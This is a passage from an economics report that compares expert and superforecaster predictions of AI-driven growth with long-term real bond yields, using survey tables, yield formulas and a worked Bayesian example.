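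One can therefore reject the inference from low yields without claiming that markets are easy to beat, but only by believing that other investors will take years to notice or that some other obstacle makes the bet unprofitable. Someone who expects other investors to change their minds within a year or two should already be betting against bonds.

Another reader suggested that many investors might have a rough probability of transformative AI within five or ten years, but hardly any have one for within thirty years. Halperin also trusts markets more over short periods.

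### Why technologists and bond investors differ

In his March 2026 interview with the Mercatus Center, Halperin noted that people in San Francisco were betting tens of billions of dollars and their careers on something like another industrial revolution arriving soon. Bond investors showed no such confidence. His interviewer, David Beckworth, thought that eventually either the technology investors would go bankrupt or growth would take off.

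Halperin thought AI companies might keep growing very quickly, as technology firms did in the late 1990s, without bringing the economy anywhere near 30% growth in the next five years. He thought a rapid acceleration might still come perhaps 20 years later.

This explanation fits ten-year bonds easily, but a thirty-year bond should reflect some chance of the later acceleration. Suppose investors see a 30% chance that 30% growth will begin in 20 years, and real rates are otherwise 3%. Under the simple formula, the ten-year real yield stays at 3% and the thirty-year yield rises to about 4.1%, a gap of 1.1 points. Halperin quoted actual ten-year and thirty-year real yields of 1.8% and 2.6% to Benzell and Fradkin, a gap of 0.8 points. Either the term premium or a modest chance of late acceleration could explain all of that gap.

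The two groups may also disagree less than their behaviour suggests. Suppose both see a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043. If an AI company would be worth 30 times as much in that case and nothing otherwise, its investors would triple their money on average. In Chow and colleagues' model, the same 10% chance raises the thirty-year real interest rate by only half a percentage point.

A market that paid out on the event itself would show investors' beliefs more directly. Halperin told Benzell and Fradkin that he knew of no long-term prediction market on when advanced AI will arrive. The closest was a contract on the exchange Kalshi about whether AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2030. A contract on economic growth in 2045 would have to pay interest on traders' deposits, or its price could be as misleading as the early odds on a presidential candidate with no realistic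 chance.

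## Forecasts and market prices on one scale

Forecasters state growth rates, probabilities and arrival dates, while bond investors only set yields. Converting a probability into a yield, or a yield into a probability, requires only a few assumptions and shows how far the two groups disagree.

### What the surveyed experts expect

The most detailed forecasts come from the survey by Karger and colleagues, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between October 2025 and February 2026. It surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and 401 members of the public.

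Respondents gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI in 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and finishes years of research in months or days.

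An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, but firms do not have to be using it yet. The table shows the average probability of rapid progress and the median forecasts of annual US growth for 2045–2049. The "AI experts" group combines the company staff and the policy researchers.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress | Growth, all things considered | Growth if progress is rapid | 80% range if progress is rapid |
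|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 16% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 18% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The median growth forecast for the rapid scenario is 4% when the economists and AI experts are pooled. No group's median is close to 30%, but some individuals' forecasts are much higher than the medians. In the rapid scenario, a quarter of the AI experts gave a central forecast of 10% or higher, and a quarter saw at least a one-in-ten chance of growth of about 16% or more.

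In written explanations summarised by Karger and colleagues, the economists mostly cited slow adoption, an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of power and chips. Some pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these problems. A few doubted that US GDP would still be a useful measure, for example because it might not count production in space.

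The survey has weaknesses. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited completed it, a task that took about eight hours, and only two of the 69 economists were from the group of prominent economists, such as Nobel laureates. The survey pages also prominently displayed past growth rates, which may have kept forecasts close to those rates.

### Whether the experts disagree about AI or about economics

Karger and colleagues split the variance of the economists' growth forecasts into four parts. About 80% comes from each economist's own uncertainty. For growth in the late 2040s, disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounts for 19% of the variance, while disagreement about the likelihood of rapid progress accounts for only 0.3%.

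The economists' median forecasts are for growth of 2.0% after slow AI progress, 2.8% after moderate progress and 3.5% after rapid progress. Weighted by the probabilities the economists assign to each scenario, these forecasts average about 2.6%. An economist who raised their probability of rapid progress from 14% to 50% would raise that average only to about 3.0%.

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. The survey is good evidence against this, but its method understates that kind of disagreement. The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it misses disagreement over which of the two is more likely. The scenarios also describe AI only in 2030. Two economists who both expect moderate progress by then may disagree completely about whether machines will do all work by 2045, and the calculation would count this as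 a disagreement about economics. This second problem hardly affects the forecasts for 2025–2029, where the result is similar, at 16% compared with 0.3%.

A separate panel run by the same institute supports the same conclusion. In February and March 2026, its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey. Yet the panel's median growth forecast for the late 2040s was only half a percentage point higher than the main survey's, both overall and in the rapid scenario. The comparison is rough because the two samples contain different people.

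The institute's June 2026 update, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, defines AGI as AI that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. On Metaculus, which uses a different definition, the median forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032 as of late July.

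None of these dates is a growth forecast. Metaculus also has a question on when world output will first grow by more than 30% in a year, but Andrews and Farboodi counted only 144 participants in that question in June 2026, compared with more than 1,900 in the one about general AI.

### A model in which growth reaches 15%

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) works out what different assumptions about AI would mean for the US economy by 2030. Anthropic's research institute published the paper. Co-author Charles Jones's work on weak links supports forecasts of much slower growth.

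| Scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Modest change | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial change | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme change | 32% higher |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios or present them as predictions. They also surveyed 10,980 US adults about their expectations of AI, and the median answers produced results close to the substantial scenario.

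The 15% is the growth rate in 2030, the model's last year, so it is not a forecast of lasting growth at that pace. Like Jones and Tonetti's model, it assumes that tasks are hard to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of 0.5. It also leaves out advances in robotics, and automating cognitive work alone might not support much more than one doubling of output, which would take about five years at 15% growth. But the model also omits some ways AI research could speed itself up, so the authors consider its estimate of that effect a lower bound.

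The extreme scenario also shows how fast growth could leave most savers no richer. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Output would be 1.32 times its level without AI, but total pay would be about 1% lower (0.45 × 1.32 = 0.59, compared with 0.60), and owners of capital would receive the whole gain. Under the simple interest-rate formula, a lasting gain shared equally by everyone would raise a thirty-year real yield by about 0.9 percentage points, or ln(1.32)/30, but the yield would not rise if the people who set bond prices lived on wages.

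### How earlier AI forecasts fared

Some famous forecasts about AI and work predicted dates that were far too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals were still hiring radiologists a decade later.

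Recent forecasts of AI test results have been too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025.

Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and found a median date of 2047 for AI that outperforms people at every task, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. Yet respondents to the same survey gave 2116 as the date by which machines could fully take over every occupation, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

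These cases suggest that AI may pass tests sooner than forecasters expect but take longer to replace workers. But there are only a handful of cases, and people remember Simon's and Hinton's predictions partly because they were wrong. Forecasts of AI's effect on growth have almost no track record. The survey by Karger and colleagues will provide some of the first good evidence when its forecasts for 2030 can be checked.

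### From a probability to a yield

Suppose there is a chance *p* that transformative AI makes an inflation-protected payment due in *T* years worthless to its holder, through either extinction or extreme wealth. The promise of that payment is then worth only 1 − *p* times as much as before, and its yield rises by

−ln(1 − *p*) / *T*

For a thirty-year bond, a 20% chance of transformation adds 0.7 percentage points to the yield and a 50% chance adds 2.3 points.

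Extinction has this effect whenever it happens before the payment is due, but faster growth has to start early in the bond's life, because people need time to become rich enough not to care about the payment.

The formula also gives *p* from the yield. If the thirty-year real yield is one percentage point higher than it would be without AI, then *p* = 1 − *e*^(−0.01 × 30), or 26%. This is an upper bound, because other forces may have caused part of the extra point.

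Milder growth would leave the payment with some value. If it keeps a share *D* of its value after a transformation, the rise in yield is

−ln(1 − *p*(1 − *D*)) / *T*

If an extra dollar is worth half as much to people who are twice as rich (γ = 1), *D* is one divided by how many times richer faster growth makes them. Twenty years of growth at 5% instead of 2% makes people about 1.8 times richer, so *D* is 0.55. The table applies this to a thirty-year bond, with faster growth starting in year 10.

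| Growth from year 10, instead of 2% | Share of value the payment keeps | Rise in yield if the chance is 20%, points | Rise if the chance is 50%, points | Highest chance that a one-point rise allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.4% | 0.7 | 2.3 | 26% |
| 15% | 7% | 0.7 | 2.1 | 28% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.6 | 1.7 | 32% |
| 5% | 55% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 57% |
| 4% | 67% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 79% |

Bond yields are therefore a poor way to distinguish 10% growth from 30% growth, since either would remove most of the payment's value. They also provide little evidence against growth of 4% or 5%. If people dislike uneven consumption more strongly (γ = 2), the 57% chance for 5% growth drops to 37%, which is still substantial.

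### What the forecasts would do to yields

Most of the published forecasts are about the arrival of capable AI, so converting them requires an assumption about how likely that AI would be to transform the economy. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu, in their 2023 review, put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if AI that can broadly replace human labour is developed. The last column uses that figure.

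| Forecast | Chance | Length of bond | Rise in yield if transformation always follows, points | Rise if it follows half the time, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists: rapid progress by 2030 | 14% | 30 years | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Institute's expert panel: AGI by 2050 | 40% | 24 years | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Metaculus: general AI by October 2032 | 50% | 30 years | at least 2.3 | at least 1.0 |

The panel gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, with a median date of 2050 if it does, so the chance of arrival by 2050 is 40%. The yields in the panel's row are upper limits, because AGI that arrived in the late 2040s would have little time to make people richer before the payment in 2050. The Metaculus figures are lower limits because they leave out the chance that general AI arrives after October 2032.

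The economists expect growth of only 3.5% after rapid progress. If rapid progress raised growth by one percentage point for thirty years, the 14% chance they give it would add about 0.1 points to the yield, not 0.5. An investor who agreed with them about both the technology and its economic effects would have almost no reason to change what she paid for a bond.

Bond yields cannot show which part of a forecast investors doubt. An investor who is certain that general AI will arrive soon, but sees only a one-in-four chance that it will transform the economy, would pay the same for a bond as one who sees a one-in-four chance that it will arrive soon but is certain that it would transform the economy if it did.

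### What today's yields allow

The hardest part is estimating what the yield would be without AI. The thirty-year real yield was 2.75% in March 2026 and may have risen since, so the last column assumes 3.25%. Both columns show the highest chance of transformation within thirty years that is consistent with the yield, assuming transformation would make the bond worthless.

| Thirty-year real yield without AI | If the actual yield is 2.75% | If the actual yield is 3.25% |
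|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 41% | 49% |
| 1.6%, its level at the end of 2022 | 29% | 39% |
| 2.25% | 14% | 26% |
| 2.75% | 0% | 14% |

The limit ranges from zero to almost 50% because ordinary interest rates are uncertain by about two percentage points. The higher figures require AI to account for all of the rise in yields since 2022, or more. Inflation and government borrowing probably explain a good part of that rise, so the lower figures are more plausible.

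But AI could also be holding yields down, for instance by leading wage earners to save more or by making government debt safer. If such effects lowered yields by half a percentage point, a one-point rise would be consistent with a 36% chance rather than 26%.

A forecaster who sees a 30% chance of transformation should expect that chance to add 1.2 percentage points to the thirty-year yield. The yield rose by almost exactly that much between the end of 2022 and March 2026. Her forecast is compatible with bond prices if AI caused nearly all of that rise. If other forces caused most of it, yields are lower than her forecast implies, and she has some reason to lower her estimate.

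### Combining a forecast with the market

Chow and colleagues concluded from low real rates that either transformation is probably far off or investors are badly wrong. Bayes' rule, which shows how far a piece of evidence should change a probability, lets a forecaster give some weight to each possibility. The inputs below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them:

- Before looking at yields, she sees a 30% chance of transformation within thirty years.
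- She thinks it equally likely that markets are informed about AI and that they are not.
- Informed markets show low yields with probability 0.2 if transformation is coming and 0.9 if it is not.
- Uninformed markets show low yields with probability 0.9 either way.

Imagine 1,000 worlds that fit these assumptions. Transformation is coming in 300 of them. Half of the 300 have informed markets, and 30 of those 150 show low yields. Of the 150 with uninformed markets, 135 do. That makes 165 worlds with low yields. Of the 700 worlds where transformation is not coming, 630 have low yields. If she observes low yields, the chance that transformation is coming is

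165 / (165 + 630) = 21%

The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others as above.

| Input | Original value | Values tried | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 30% | 10% to 50% | 6% to 38% |
| Chance that markets are informed | 50% | 10% to 90% | 28% to 11% |
| Low yields in informed markets if transformation is coming | 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.6 | 18% to 26% |
| Low yields in informed markets if it is not | 0.9 | 0.6 to 0.99 | 24% to 20% |
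| Low yields in uninformed markets | 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.99 | 18% to 21% |

The starting probability matters most. Someone who starts at 8%, in the middle of the range from historical base rates, ends at 5% after taking bond yields into account. Someone who starts at 60%, the low end of Halperin's odds for 2050, ends at 48% using the same bond yields.

Her estimate also depends on how likely she thinks it is that markets are informed. Even if she were certain that they were, her 30% would drop only to 9%, because informed markets in the example can still show low yields when transformation is coming.

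That probability of 0.2 may be too low. Even the best-informed investor in 2026 might be unable to know what AI will do in 2045, in which case yields would look much the same whether or not transformation was coming. Maresca's model, in which growth reaches 11% while yields hardly move, is another reason to raise the probability. The abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution includes advice to be cautious about treating long-term yields as a signal of what markets expect from AI. If the probability were 0.9, the same as when transformation is not coming, low yields would be no evidence either way and she would stay at 30%.

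The example also assumes that yields are low. They are lower than near-certainty of explosive growth would imply, but high compared with the past two decades. Suppose she treats them as high instead, and thinks high yields have probability 0.6 in informed markets if transformation is coming and 0.3 if it is not, and probability 0.3 in uninformed markets either way. Her estimate then rises from 30% to 39%. Before applying the rule, she has to decide how much of the rise in yields could be due to inflation and government borrowing.
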